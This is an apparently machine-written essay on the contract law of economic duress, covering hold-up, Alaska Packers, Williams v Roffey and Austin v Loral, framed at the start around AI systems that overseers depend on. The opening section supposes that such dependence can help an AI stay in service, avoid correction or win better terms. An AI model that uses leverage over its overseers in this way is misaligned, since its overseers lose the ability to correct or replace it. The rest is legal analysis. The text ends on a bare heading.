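# Economic duress in contract law and AI systems that cannot be replaced

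## What economic duress is and why it bears on AI

Economic duress is a contract law doctrine that lets a party cancel an agreement it accepted under illegitimate economic pressure, when it had no reasonable alternative. Most cases come from ordinary commerce, such as when a shipyard demands more money for a half-built tanker or a supplier will deliver only at a new price.

The doctrine of economic duress bears on whether an AI's overseers should be bound by concessions they make when they cannot manage without it. The overseers are the people or organisation entitled to correct, retrain, replace or shut down the AI. They may keep the right to switch it off but depend on it too heavily to do so, for example because they have rebuilt a payments office around the system and no longer employ anyone who could do the work by hand. This dependence can help the AI, or whoever runs it, to stay in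 service, avoid a correction or get better terms, although the overseers still have all their formal powers.

Courts have dealt with a similar position between businesses. The dependent party, such as a buyer that has turned away other suppliers or a landowner whose foundation is half built, would suffer serious loss if the other side stopped work or supply. The pressing party uses this need to obtain a concession, usually a new price or the release of an old claim. The dependent party has every right to refuse, but that right may be worth very little. Whether the courts' answers suit an AI that its overseers cannot replace depends on exactly what judges look for, which they worked out in disputes about ships, building work and airline tickets.

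### Contracts, modifications and the power to cancel

Suppose a manufacturer agrees in January to deliver 1,000 pumps in June for £50 each. If the pumps do not arrive, the manufacturer has failed to do what the contract requires, which is called a breach. The buyer can then claim damages, a sum that puts it in roughly the position it would have been in if the pumps had arrived on time. The two sides can also agree in April to raise the price to £60. An agreed change like this to a contract already in force is called a contract modification. Many modifications are sensible. For example, steel may become more expensive, or the buyer may want the pumps sooner, and both sides prefer a new price to a lawsuit.

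A court may refuse to enforce the new price on either of two grounds. The first is a lack of consideration, which is something of value given in return for a promise. Common-law courts (those of England, the United States and other countries whose law descends from England's) normally require it, and a buyer who pays £60 for the same pumps seems to receive nothing new. The second is duress, which concerns how the manufacturer obtained the promise and can apply even if the buyer received something in return.

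An agreement made under duress is voidable, meaning it is valid until the wronged party chooses to cancel it, whereas a void agreement was never a contract. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts illustrates the difference. This summary of American contract law, published in 1981 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, is not legislation, but judges often follow it. Open Casebook's *Defenses*, a set of teaching materials, reprints its sections on duress with their official comments. Under section 174, if A grasps B's hand and forces it to write B's name, there is no contract. If A only threatens B, B has still made a kind of choice, and section 175 lets B decide whether the contract stands. The difference matters because B can later confirm a voidable contract, and an innocent third person who buys property that A got from B by threats may be able to keep it.

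### Hold-up

A party with a valid contract can still come to need the other side badly, often because it has made an investment that it cannot use elsewhere. Economists call it hold-up when the other side takes advantage of that investment to obtain better terms.

Suppose a supplier agrees to make a special valve for a single customer, at £150,000 for the whole order. Nobody else wants the valve. The supplier must first spend £100,000 adapting its machines, and materials and wages will come to another £30,000, so it expects a profit of £20,000. Before adapting the machines, it would turn down any price below £130,000. Afterwards, it cannot recover the £100,000, so any price above £30,000 leaves it better off than walking away with nothing. The customer then says it will pay £60,000 or cancel. The supplier gives in, because it loses £70,000 on the job if it accepts and £100,000 if it refuses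 and gets nothing.

The original contract should prevent this. The supplier could refuse, sue for breach and recover £120,000, which is the price less the £30,000 it no longer has to spend, leaving it with its £20,000 profit. A supplier is therefore most vulnerable to hold-up when a lawsuit would take too long or cost too much, for example because its bank will not wait two years for a judgment. A customer that has designed its product around the valve may depend just as heavily on the supplier.

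The risk of such a hold-up does harm even when nobody carries one out. A supplier that sees it coming will refuse to adapt its machines or will want the money in advance, and a useful trade may never happen. Courts therefore have a reason to undo modifications that one side extracted by hold-up. But if they undo too many, a supplier in real trouble also loses, because it cannot rely on a new price that the customer freely offered to keep it going. Much of the law of economic duress is an attempt to distinguish these two kinds of modification.

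### The three elements in English law

The leading modern statement of the law is in the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Lord Burrows set out the elements of duress, and the other four judges accepted them, though they disagreed with him on other matters. The claimant must show that there was an illegitimate threat or other illegitimate pressure, that this pressure caused it to enter the contract, and, where the pressure is economic, that it had no reasonable alternative to giving in. Lord Burrows noted that this last requirement does not seem to apply to other forms of duress.

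Illegitimate pressure is pressure the law does not accept as a means of obtaining agreement. The usual example in commercial cases is a threat to break an existing contract. "Illegitimate" is wider than "unlawful", so it can include lawful-act duress, in which one party threatens to do something it is legally free to do. The judges in the same case disagreed about the limits of lawful-act duress. Every negotiation involves some pressure, so the law has to distinguish illegitimate pressure from the ordinary kind. In a 1976 case that Lord Hodge quoted in the UK Supreme Court, two judges listed the ordinary ways of obtaining consent, including advice, persuasion and commercial pressure, and observed that the law treats only some, such as fraud and coercion, as unacceptable.

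Causation requires the pressure to be a "significant cause" of the agreement, but not necessarily the only one. Lord Goff set out this test in 1992, and Lord Burrows adopted it. A reasonable alternative is something the dependent party could practicably have done in the time it had instead of giving in, such as buying from another supplier able to deliver by the deadline. The lack of any such supplier was decisive in *Austin v Loral*, a 1971 New York case.

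Under these elements, a dependent party can be thinking clearly and still be under duress. In 1983 Lord Diplock said that the victim of economic duress may know precisely what it is signing and why, and that the legal objection is to the pressure that induced the signature. He rejected the older description of a will "overborne" by pressure, which suggests a victim unable to think. Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, make the same point with the standard example of a robbery. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint weighs the options and chooses deliberately, but nobody thinks the choice is binding.

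They use two cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty to show that duress depends on what the person making the threat has a right to do. A man wants to get into the VIP area of a club that is short of money. In one case he threatens to stop coming, and in the other he threatens to spread false rumours. Either would cost the club $1,000 in profit, so the owner is presumably just as anxious in both. Yet the owner's consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second, because the man is free to stay away but has no right to slander anyone. The cases work well against psychological theories of duress, but they help less with hold-up, where one party may threaten something it has every right to do and the harm comes from the other side's dependence.

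Desperate need alone is not duress either. Kiener and Patterson take their argument for this from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. No one wants to need chemotherapy, but a person with cancer wants to be able to give valid consent to it. If bad circumstances alone made agreements voidable, few people would make agreements with anyone in bad circumstances.

The results can be harsh, as in *Batsakis v Demotsis*, a 1949 Texas case in Open Casebook about a loan in occupied Greece. In April 1942 a woman who could not reach her money in America borrowed 500,000 drachmas to support her family, and signed a promise to repay $2,000 with interest at 8 per cent. By her account the drachmas were worth $25. The trial court awarded the lender $750, but the appeal court gave him the full $2,000 plus interest because she got exactly what she contracted for. The judges decided the appeal on consideration and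 did not address duress, so the case is no authority on threats. But it shows how little weight a common-law court may give to hardship and a lopsided price when nobody has made an improper threat.

### Sections 175 and 176 of the Restatement

American law uses nearly the same elements under different names. Under section 175 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a contract is voidable if an improper threat by the other party induced the victim's assent and left the victim no reasonable alternative. Under the comments reprinted in Open Casebook, the threat must have substantially contributed to the victim's decision, and the test is subjective. Courts once asked whether the threat would have moved a brave man, or a person of ordinary firmness. The drafters dropped this standard as vague and impractical, and remarked that timid people most need protection.

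Section 175 also covers threats by someone outside the contract. If B enters a contract with A because of C's threats, B can cancel it unless A acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the threats, and gave value or otherwise relied on the deal.

Which threats are improper is the subject of section 176. Its first group has four kinds:

- a threat of a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as assault or wrongfully keeping someone's goods), or a threat that would itself be a crime or tort if it succeeded in obtaining property;
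- a threat of criminal prosecution, even against someone whom the pressing party honestly believes to be guilty;
- a threat to use civil process, such as a lawsuit, if the pressing party makes it in bad faith;
- a threat that breaches the duty of good faith and fair dealing under an existing contract with the person threatened.

For these four kinds of threat, a court does not ask whether the resulting bargain was fair. The last kind matters most for contract modifications, and it does not cover every threat to break a contract. The comments compare two versions of a building job. In the first, a contractor who has agreed to dig a cellar hits solid rock that nobody foresaw, and refuses to finish unless the owner agrees to nine times the original price. If that is a reasonable price for digging through rock, the owner is bound by it. In the second, there is no rock, but the contractor stops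 halfway and refuses to finish unless the owner also hires him to dig a cellar under another building. That second contract is voidable. The owner has no other choice in either version, but the outcomes differ because only in the first does the contractor have a legitimate commercial reason connected with the job.

The English High Court reasoned similarly in *DSND Subsea v Petroleum Geo-Services* (2000). DSND was installing pipes at an oil field for Petroleum Geo-Services. It suspended part of the work until the two companies had settled who would bear the loss if some untested equipment jammed. Mr Justice Dyson held that even if the suspension was a breach, it was not illegitimate pressure, because DSND was acting reasonably and in good faith in a very difficult situation. He added that stopping work merely to extract more pay would have been illegitimate.

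The second group in section 176 applies only if the resulting exchange is not on fair terms. A threat is then improper if carrying it out would harm the other side without significantly benefiting the party making it, if that party's earlier unfair dealing made the threat much more effective, or if it is "otherwise a use of power for illegitimate ends".

The examples show where the drafters wanted to draw the line. If a regular seller leads a buyer to expect the usual price until it is too late to buy elsewhere, then demands far more, a court can undo the contract. But if the seller misled nobody and just found that the buyer was in great need and the goods were scarce, the high price stands. A court can also undo a contract with a municipal water company that would connect a new development only at a price far above what it charges similar customers. The scarce-goods seller and the water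 company both profit from a need they did not create. In the comments, the drafters attribute the seller's high price to "general economic forces" and treat the water company's as an abuse of its power over the water supply. They do not really explain how to recognise such an abuse in a new setting, and they concede that the proper limits of bargaining are hard to define precisely.

### Two neighbouring doctrines

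Radcliffe Chambers' *Undue Influence and Duress* (2019) quotes Lord Nicholls's description of two forms of undue influence. One is overt improper pressure, which overlaps with duress. The other is the abuse of a relationship in which one person has gained ascendancy over another. Duress requires no such relationship, so the dependent party may be dealing with a stranger whose advice it would never trust.

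A bargain can be unconscionable without any threat. One party exploits a weakness of the other, such as inexperience or confusion in old age, to get a clearly disadvantageous contract from someone without independent advice. Duress requires illegitimate pressure, and it can protect even an experienced company that has legal advice. However, Lord Burrows did not rule out that a company's very weak bargaining position might one day count as the weakness needed for an unconscionable bargain.

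### Losing the right to cancel

Because the agreement is only voidable, the dependent party has to act fairly soon to set it aside. The standard example is *North Ocean Shipping v Hyundai Construction (The Atlantic Baron)*, reported in 1979. Hyundai had agreed to build a tanker at a fixed price in US dollars. The dollar then lost a tenth of its value, and Hyundai threatened not to complete the ship unless the price rose by 10 per cent. The owners had a valuable charter waiting with Shell, and in June 1973 they agreed to pay, in a message that reserved their rights. They then paid the extra without protest. Hyundai delivered the tanker in November 1974, and the owners first made a legal claim eight months later. Mr Justice Mocatta held that the threat was economic duress and that the new price had been voidable, but the owners still lost because they had affirmed the new price through their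 later actions and their failure to act.

Under Lord Diplock's 1983 formula, time begins to count once the pressure has stopped working on the victim's mind. The victim's consent is "revocable unless approbated", so the victim can withdraw it unless it approves the agreement after that point. In the DSND case, Mr Justice Dyson found no duress, but said that even if he had, he would have refused to set the agreement aside because of how PGS behaved after signing the new terms in September 1998. By late October PGS was free of any pressure and one of its managers was discussing duress with its solicitor. In November it complained in writing that DSND was not honouring those same terms, and it first alleged duress in February 1999. The textbook that Mr Justice Dyson relied on treats delay as evidence that the victim has accepted the agreement, but not as a bar in itself. New York judges put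 it more strictly, holding in *Port Chester Electrical Construction Corp* that a victim who does not act promptly has chosen to keep the contract. In that case the duress, if any, ended in November 1951 and the claim came in February 1953.

Protest at the time of signing is distinct from prompt action afterwards and is not one of the three elements, but it helps, mainly as evidence. PGS's letters to DSND contained no protest, its internal memoranda did not mention duress, and the negotiators had gone out to dinner together. The judge found this very hard to reconcile with the claim that PGS had signed under blackmail. But a party that still needs the other's performance has good reason not to annoy it, and on Lord Diplock's formula, silence while the pressure lasts does not amount to approval. The owners risk being taken to approve the new price later, if they still treat it as an ordinary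 debt once the ship is in harbour.

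## Alaska Packers (1902) and Williams v Roffey (1989): extra pay for work already promised

Courts dealt with hold-up long before they had a doctrine of economic duress. In older English law, according to Sutton's *Duress by Threatened Breach of Contract* (1974), duress meant threats of death, injury or imprisonment, and a threat to someone's property was not enough to undo a contract. A party that gave in to a threat to stop work therefore usually argued that its promise of more money lacked consideration, because it had received nothing new in return. The best-known American example is *Alaska Packers* (1902), which arose from a salmon cannery in Alaska.

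### The stoppage at Pyramid Harbor

In March 1900, a group of men in San Francisco agreed to sail to Pyramid Harbor, Alaska, and fish for the season. Their employer, the Alaska Packers' Association, would pay each man $50 plus two cents for every red salmon he helped to catch. In April, 21 of them signed further papers that raised the fixed sum to $60 for the same work.

On 19 May, soon after they arrived, the men stopped work together. They told the superintendent that they would go back to San Francisco unless the company paid each of them $100 instead of the agreed $50 or $60. The company had about $150,000 invested in the cannery, and it could not get another crew in time because the place was remote and the short season was just opening.

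The superintendent tried for several days to get the men back to work on the old terms. On 22 May he gave in and had his clerk copy out the contracts with $100 in place of the old sums. By his own account, he warned the men that he had no authority to change anything. When they returned to San Francisco in October, the company refused to pay more than the original rates. The men took that money under protest, signed releases of any further claim, and sued for the rest.

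The men won at first. In *Domenico v. Alaska Packers' Ass'n* (1901), Judge De Haven of the United States District Court for the Northern District of California held that the company was free to replace the old contract with a new one. The company could have sued the men for breach instead, but probably saw no point because they could not have paid the damages. He called the new contract "mutually beneficial", since the men got reasonable pay and the company got to use its cannery. The releases did not bar the men's claim, because admiralty courts protect seamen who sign away what they are owed. He considered duress but said only that the facts did not show it. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the modern elements of duress, given that the men had threatened a breach and the company had no other crew.

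The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, reversed the judgment in *Alaska Packers' Ass'n v. Domenico* (1902). Judge Ross assumed for the sake of argument that the superintendent had authority to agree to the $100, but held that the promise failed for lack of consideration because the men had offered only the services they already owed. He also discussed coercion at some length, though it was not the legal ground for the decision. He wrote that the men had stopped work "without any valid cause", and he quoted a Minnesota court's statement that a party who does this "takes an unjustifiable advantage of the necessities of the other party".

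Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, thinks some lawyers read too much into Alaska Packers when they take it to mean that extra pay for the same work is never enforceable. He points out that the judges tied their conclusion to the circumstances and raised no doubt about the earlier rise from $50 to $60. The company had paid the $60 without argument, so the judges did not need to rule on it, and their silence is weak evidence of what they thought. The two raises are still a useful contrast, because the company agreed to $60 while the men were in San Francisco, where it could presumably have hired others, and to $100 when it could not.

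### The dispute over the nets

The fishermen said they had asked for more money because the company's nets were rotten and much of their pay depended on the catch. At two cents a fish, an extra $50 equaled the pay for catching 2,500 salmon. The state of the nets also mattered legally, because a company that supplied useless nets would have broken the contract first.

The witnesses disagreed about the nets, and Judge De Haven rejected the men's account largely because the company's profits depended on the catch. He took it as a "self-evident fact" that the company wanted the men to have good equipment, and thought it highly improbable that it had given them bad nets. The Ninth Circuit let this finding stand because he had seen and heard the witnesses.

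A century later, the legal scholar Debora Threedy revisited the history of the case in *A Fish Story* (2001), and she argues that the judge disbelieved the men because of his assumption about motive. It did not occur to him that there could be too many fish, or that the company might be saving money on equipment. A cannery can pack only so many salmon in a season, and beyond that number better nets would gain it nothing.

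Threedy also considers the possibility, suggested by the trial transcript, that nobody was lying. In her summary, reprinted in H2O's *A note about Alaska Packers v. Domenico*, the nets may have been serviceable but unique to that fishery. Most of the men were new to Alaska and not fluent in English, and they may have mistaken unfamiliar nets for bad ones. She also questions whether the company was at the men's mercy, and looks at changes in the labour market as another source of their discontent.

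These possibilities, some of which exclude each other, show how much the usual story depends on one finding of fact. If the nets were bad, the men were asking for something like compensation. If they misjudged good nets, they made an honest mistake at a very bad time for the company. The appeal court's reasoning on consideration applies equally to an honest mistake and to extortion, because in both cases the men promised only the work they already owed.

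### The pre-existing duty rule

The decision applied the pre-existing duty rule, under which a promise to do what one already owes the other party is not consideration, so a promise of extra pay in return for it is not binding. English lawyers traditionally trace the rule to *Stilk v Myrick* (1809), a King's Bench case about a voyage from London to the Baltic and back.

Two of the crew deserted, and the captain could not replace them at Cronstadt. He agreed to share the deserters' wages among the remaining men if he could not find two more hands at Gothenburg. He found nobody, and the crew sailed the ship home short-handed. One of them, who earned £5 a month, sued for his share of the extra pay.

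The defence relied on an earlier case in which Lord Kenyon had refused to enforce a similar promise. He feared that if such promises were enforced, sailors would let a ship sink unless the captain agreed to any extravagant demand. The Attorney-General, who appeared for the sailor, answered that this captain had been under no such pressure, because he had made the agreement on shore with the ship in no danger. He argued that the law should stop sailors from forcing concessions out of a captain in an emergency, but should not deny them what a captain had freely offered for their extra labour.

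Lord Ellenborough decided the case without answering that question. He held that the men "had sold all their services till the voyage should be completed", and that desertion was one of the emergencies they had undertaken to deal with, so they had given nothing in return for the extra pay. He said the case would have been quite different if they had been free to leave the ship at Cronstadt, presumably because staying would then have been something they had not already promised.

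This account comes from the law reporter Campbell. Another reporter, Espinasse, published the case too, and Luther (2018), in *Campbell, Espinasse and the sailors*, describes the two versions as a famous example of conflicting reports. In Espinasse's version, the decision appears to depend on public policy, which is closer to Lord Kenyon's worry about threats at sea. Later lawyers generally accepted Campbell's version, so the rule became one about consideration.

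Under Campbell's version, a judge has to decide only whether the party who was promised more also gave anything new. Pressure makes no difference. The captain at Cronstadt and the superintendent at Pyramid Harbor both needed crews they could not replace. Neither man's promise was binding, even though the captain made an offer on shore and the superintendent gave in to men who had already stopped work.

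Sutton thought that by 1974 the rule's only remaining justification was that it prevented extortion, and that it did this badly. One fault is that it may force judges to strike down a fair adjustment. In *Goebel v Linn*, a Michigan case of 1882, an ice company refused to keep supplying a brewery at the agreed price after the local ice crop failed. The brewers had a large stock of beer and could not get ice elsewhere, so they agreed to pay much more. Judge Cooley enforced the new price. He reasoned that if the failed crop meant the old price would ruin the ice company, the old contract was worth little to the brewers, and it would be very strange if that contract stopped both sides from saving their businesses. He added that the company's conduct would have been "reprehensible" if it could have performed and was only exploiting the brewers' need.

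Judge De Haven relied heavily on *Goebel*, a Michigan case, when he found for the fishermen, although nothing like the failed ice crop in that case had happened at Pyramid Harbor. The Ninth Circuit accepted that *Goebel* had unusual facts, but held that if it stood for a general rule, the rule was wrong.

The opposite fault is that a party can get round the rule by giving something small in return. In the *Atlantic Baron* dispute, the shipyard, Hyundai, matched the extra 10 per cent with an increase in the letter of credit that secured the return of the owners' instalments if it defaulted. Mr Justice Mocatta accepted this increase as consideration for the higher price. The added security was worth far less to the owners than the extra they had to pay, but courts do not normally ask whether consideration is adequate. The owners therefore had to rely on duress.

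### Williams v Roffey and the practical benefit

The English Court of Appeal loosened the rule in *Williams v. Roffey Bros. & Nicholls (Contractors) Ltd* (1989). Roffey Brothers had a contract to refurbish 27 flats in Twynholm Mansions, a London block, with a penalty clause for finishing late. They hired Lester Williams to do the carpentry for £20,000.

By the end of March 1986, Williams was in financial difficulty because the price was too low and he had not supervised his workers properly. Roffey's own surveyor, Mr Cottrell, thought that a reasonable price would have been £23,783, and that a main contractor that pays a subcontractor too little acts against its own interests, because it will never get the job finished without paying more. He persuaded the managing director to offer a bonus. On 9 April, Roffey promised another £10,300, payable at £575 for each flat as Williams completed it.

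This brought the total to £30,300, about £6,500 more than the price the surveyor thought reasonable, which suggests that Roffey was paying to avoid delay as well as to correct the original figure. Williams carried on and substantially finished eight more flats, but Roffey paid him only another £1,500, and Williams stopped work at the end of May. Roffey brought in other carpenters, finished late and incurred a week's penalty. When Williams sued, Roffey argued that its promise of extra money lacked consideration.

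Roffey's barrister admitted that his clients had hoped the promise of extra pay would keep Williams working, help them avoid the penalty, and save them the trouble and expense of finding someone else. But he argued that these benefits were only practical, and that Roffey had received nothing in law because Williams had promised only what he already owed, which was to do the carpentry on time.

The judges unanimously rejected this argument. Lord Justice Glidewell set out when a practical benefit is enough, and Australian Contract Law's *Williams v Roffey Bros* summarises his conditions. One party has agreed to supply work or goods for payment, and before it finishes, the second party has reason to doubt that it will. The second party promises extra money for performance on time and, as a result, gains a benefit or avoids a loss. That benefit can count as consideration as long as the first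 party did not obtain the promise by economic duress or fraud. The judgments also mention a benefit that Roffey's barrister had left out, the replacement of a haphazard way of paying Williams with a fixed sum per flat.

The judges said they were not overruling *Stilk v Myrick*. A promise to pay more for nothing still needed a deed, a formal document that makes a promise binding without consideration. But the captain in *Stilk* also gained something in practice, since the remaining crew brought his ship home. It is hard to see how he could win on consideration under Lord Justice Glidewell's conditions, unless a court found that the men had given him no reason to doubt they would finish the voyage.

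### Why duress took over the work

The obvious objection to the practical benefit test is that the victim of a hold-up nearly always receives such a benefit. A dependent party gives in because it would rather pay more than lose the other side's performance. By agreeing to the $100, the Alaska Packers' Association kept its crew, saved its season and avoided having to look for replacements, who could not have arrived in time. Roffey's barrister listed almost exactly the same benefits.

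The new deal benefits the company only if the court compares it with a breach. Compared with the original contract, it cost the company another $40 or $50 a man for the same work. The benefit is also larger the more the company depends on the workers. A company with a $150,000 cannery and no other crew gains more by giving in than one that can hire another carpenter next week. A judge who looked only for practical benefit would therefore find it most easily in the worst hold-ups.

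This is why the exclusion of duress is so important in Lord Justice Glidewell's list. In the extracts reproduced by Australian Contract Law, Lord Justice Purchas observes that Williams could have broken the contract deliberately to cut his losses, and that it is normally "distinctly unattractive" for a party to rely on its own breach to establish consideration. He agreed with the result with some hesitation, on the basis that a party who used duress would not benefit. O'Sullivan and Hilliard write in their textbook *The Law of Contract*, quoted in *Economic Duress or Practical Benefit which one is it*, that duress has been "replacing consideration as the limiting principle" for one-sided changes to a contract.

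The change lets courts ask, as the Attorney-General had in 1809, whether one side forced the concession or the other offered it. But it also weakens the dependent party's position. The Alaska company's promise lacked consideration and so never bound it, which meant the company could wait until the men were back in San Francisco and refuse to pay. If there is consideration, the new price stands unless the dependent party proves duress and acts in time to set it aside.

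A demanded concession is also harder to tell from an offered one than *Williams v Roffey* makes it seem. There the contractor's own surveyor suggested the extra money, and Roffey's defence was that the carpenter had given no consideration for it. But a carpenter who knows about a penalty clause might get the same offer by mentioning his debts and waiting. Some demands are proper, as in the Restatement's example of the contractor who hits rock. Who spoke first is useful evidence of pressure, but a court still has to find out why the dependent party agreed and what it expected to happen if it refused.

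### The American replacements

American lawmakers changed the rule more directly. Section 2-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have adopted in various versions, lets parties change a contract for the sale of goods without consideration, but they must act in good faith. Under the official comment, which Elhauge quotes, "the extortion of a 'modification' without legitimate commercial reason" has no effect. The comment adds that good faith may in some situations require a reason that can be shown objectively. A market shift that turns the contract into a loss may be enough, even if it would not excuse the seller from performing.

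The ice company in *Goebel* would probably satisfy this test if the failed ice crop had made the old price ruinous. A seller that could still supply at a profit, and demanded more only because the buyer had no other supplier, would fail it even if it promised some small extra in return.

Section 89 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts has a similar rule for other contracts, such as those for building work or employment. A change is binding without new consideration if it is "fair and equitable in view of circumstances not anticipated by the parties" when they made the contract. The comments again call for an objectively demonstrable reason for the change.

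Elhauge stresses that a foreseeable event can still count as "not anticipated", because the comments include an event that the parties foresaw as a remote possibility but did not adequately cover in the contract. The examples include a 17 per cent rise in costs, and an employee who tells his employer that he is leaving because another firm has offered him more. If the employer then agrees to a raise, it is binding, even though the employee had already promised to do the same work for less.

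The Supreme Court of Rhode Island used this approach in 1974. A contractor had agreed to collect all the refuse in the city of Newport for five years at $137,000 a year. In the third year he asked for another $10,000 a year because the amount of refuse had grown unexpectedly, and the city agreed. The court enforced the increase. The old rule would have counted against him, because he had already promised to collect all the refuse, however much there was.

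Section 89 has a gap too, because it may not enforce extra pay that was offered for sensible reasons. In *Williams v Roffey*, the price was too low from the start and the carpenter's poor supervision caused part of his trouble, so an American court might find no new circumstance that justified the contractor's offer of an extra £10,300. The fishermen at Pyramid Harbor would also lose on the facts that the courts found. They would have a much better case if the nets really were rotten. An honest but mistaken belief that the nets were rotten would probably not help them under section 89, since it is not an objectively demonstrable reason for higher pay.

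## Austin v Loral (1971): a buyer with no other supplier in time

When judges began to rely on duress instead of consideration, they needed a way to tell whether a party that agreed to pay more had really had no choice. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, addressed this in *Austin Instrument v Loral Corp* (1971), a dispute about gears for Navy radar sets. Chief Judge Fuld wrote for a four-to-three majority.

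### The gears for the radar sets

In July 1965 the US Navy gave Loral a $6 million contract to make radar sets. The contract set a delivery schedule, fixed in advance the damages Loral would owe for lateness (liquidated damages), and let the Navy cancel if Loral defaulted. The sets needed about 40 precision gear parts, and Loral ordered 23 of these from Austin Instrument, a small manufacturer that began deliveries in early 1966.

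Loral won a second Navy contract in May 1966, and Austin bid to supply all 40 parts for it. On 15 July, Loral told Austin's president that it would buy from Austin only the parts on which Austin was the lowest bidder. He refused to take an order for fewer than 40. The next day he said that Austin would stop deliveries under the first subcontract unless Loral ordered all 40 parts and paid much higher prices under that subcontract, including for parts already delivered. Austin stopped delivering soon afterwards.

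Loral contacted ten other manufacturers. The best offer was to begin deliveries in October, but Loral needed the gears for radar sets due in September, October and November. On 22 July it wrote to Austin that it had "feverishly surveyed other sources of supply" and had no choice but to accept. Austin resumed deliveries, and Loral met its commitments to the Navy on both contracts.

Austin made its last delivery in July 1967, and three days later Loral asked for its money back. In September the companies sued each other, Austin for about $17,750 that Loral still owed on the second subcontract, and Loral for about $22,250, the total of the price increases on the first. The increases were less than half of one per cent of the Navy contract, so paying them was much cheaper than risking cancellation.

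The trial court rejected Loral's claim because Loral had not shown that it was unable to get the parts elsewhere in time, and a closely divided appeal court agreed. On 6 July 1971 the Court of Appeals reversed, holding that the evidence showed "a classic case" of duress and that Loral could recover the price increases. But Loral had not challenged the second subcontract, which Austin obtained by the same threat, so Austin kept its award of the $17,750.

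Judge Bergan, writing for the three dissenters, thought the facts were far less clear. On Austin's account, Loral had broken an understanding about which parts it would buy, and Austin had only asked Loral to allow for the factory's usual holiday closure. The witnesses also disagreed about whether other suppliers were available. The lower courts had resolved these disputes in Austin's favour, and Bergan thought the Court of Appeals should not disturb their findings. Fuld replied that the majority was only correcting how those courts had applied the law to the facts. His reply is not entirely convincing, because whether a buyer has looked hard enough for another supplier depends heavily on the facts of its trade. Later judges have often sent that question to trial.

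### What Loral could have done instead

Under the rule in Fuld's opinion, a threat to break a contract is wrongful, but it is not economic duress unless the buyer could not get the goods from another source and an ordinary lawsuit for breach would have been inadequate. Austin suggested several things Loral could have done, and the judges considered each against Loral's own delivery deadlines. Canadian judges similarly ask whether the threatened party had a "practical alternative".

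Austin first pointed out that Loral had given it until September to resume deliveries, which did not suggest an emergency. A Loral official testified that this extension was a formality, because Austin's president had told him some parts would come in August. The parts for the September radar sets arrived on 1 September, and Loral had to work "around the clock" to finish on time. Using any other supplier would have made Loral late in both September and October. The supplier with the best offer promised only to start deliveries in October and did not say when it would complete the order.

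The judges disagreed more sharply about how hard Loral had to look for other suppliers. The ten manufacturers were its entire list of approved vendors, firms whose products and facilities it had inspected and found satisfactory. Judge Bergan noted that a trade registry listed many other suppliers, and that Loral admitted it had asked only firms it knew. The majority thought it unreasonable to make Loral buy parts for military equipment, which had to meet the strictest engineering standards, from firms it did not know or had found unsatisfactory.

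The majority seems right about these gears, since inspecting a new factory would presumably have used up much of the time Loral had. But the same reasoning lets a buyer limit its own options through its purchasing rules. That reasoning would be harder to defend for a product such as ice, which almost any supplier can provide to the same standard.

Austin also argued that Loral should have asked the Navy for more time. Fuld gave several reasons why it did not have to. The government was a large part of Loral's business, and Loral feared losing future contracts. It could not have said how long an extension it needed, because no other supplier had promised a date for full supply. There was also legal authority that a subcontractor's failure does not excuse the main contractor. These are good reasons to expect that the Navy would have refused or thought less of Loral, but asking would have done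 Loral little harm, and nobody knows how the Navy would have answered.

### Would a lawsuit have been enough?

Loral could have refused to pay more, accepted that Austin had broken the contract, and sued for damages. Fuld dismissed this option in a few lines, because Loral would still have needed gears. A court might have awarded the extra cost of buying them elsewhere, and perhaps the sums that Loral owed the Navy for lateness. But the radar sets would still have been late, and the value of government contracts that a company might have won is very hard to prove. Damages work much better when the buyer can use money to replace what it lost.

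A lawsuit can be an adequate remedy even if it is unattractive. *Defendants Did Not Demonstrate That the Doctrine of Economic Distress Voided the Purchase Agreement* (New York Appellate Digest, 2019) reports a case about the sale of four McDonald's restaurants. Before the buyers agreed to change the contract, they had considered two ways of suing the sellers. The judges held that the buyers could not claim duress, because both options were available even if neither was desirable. The buyers had also offered no proof that nobody else could have performed the contract.

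A clean-energy company in Texas did better in *Rhythm Energy, Inc. v V3 Capital Group, LLC*, which Judge Masley decided in 2024. The company said its lender had stopped providing the promised money. It wanted to repay its debt and borrow elsewhere, but the lender would not release its claims over the company's assets unless the company forgave the earlier breaches. Masley cited *Austin v Loral* and allowed the case to continue, because a lawsuit "might not have been a viable option".

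A dependent party may also be able to stop the breach before it happens by asking a court for an injunction, which is an order to do something or refrain from it. In an emergency, judges can grant one within days. The law firm Warner Norcross + Judd explains in *I Protest Escaping the Offer You Can't Refuse* why this matters to car-parts makers that hold almost no stock. A judge may well agree that a demand for a higher price breaks the contract, but without an emergency order the parts will stop arriving long before the judge can decide.

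Some buyers do get such an order. Whitlatch (2026), in *Supply Chain & Tariff Update*, describes a dispute between Webasto, which makes car sunroofs, and Meteor, allegedly the only supplier of some essential parts. A federal court in Michigan granted an emergency order in January 2026, and in February it required Meteor to continue supplying on the existing terms. According to BCLP's *Hobson's choice the latest on economic duress*, Opel and Renault failed to get an injunction against Mitras, the only supplier of a mount for a front bumper. With 24 hours' worth of parts left, they agreed to pay what Mitras wanted. An English judge later held that agreement voidable.

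An injunction also depends on whether the supplier has promised to keep supplying. Meteor's contract covered between 65 and 100 per cent of Webasto's needs, which the court thought definite enough to bind Meteor. In *MSSC, Inc v Airboss Flexible Products Co*, a 2023 Michigan case summarised by Justia, the buyer's standing order listed parts but gave no quantities. LexBlog explains that a supplier under such an arrangement may refuse further orders and ask for a higher price. A buyer that misreads its contract may therefore wrongly believe it has a good lawsuit.

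### Why Loral could wait a year

Finally, Austin argued that Loral had waited too long, since it complained only in July 1967, long after the first subcontract had ended. Loral said it was afraid of another stoppage, and Fuld thought this perfectly reasonable given what Austin had already done. Austin could have stopped deliveries again at any time until it had delivered every part.

Austin had prolonged this danger itself by demanding the order for all 40 parts. That made it Loral's only supplier of gears for the second Navy contract, and it kept the power to stop production for another year. The owners of the *Atlantic Baron* did not have this excuse for their eight-month delay, because they already had their tanker. The majority in *Austin* did not say how long a dependent party could stay silent if its dependence had no foreseeable end.

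### A carrier, a foundry and a national forest

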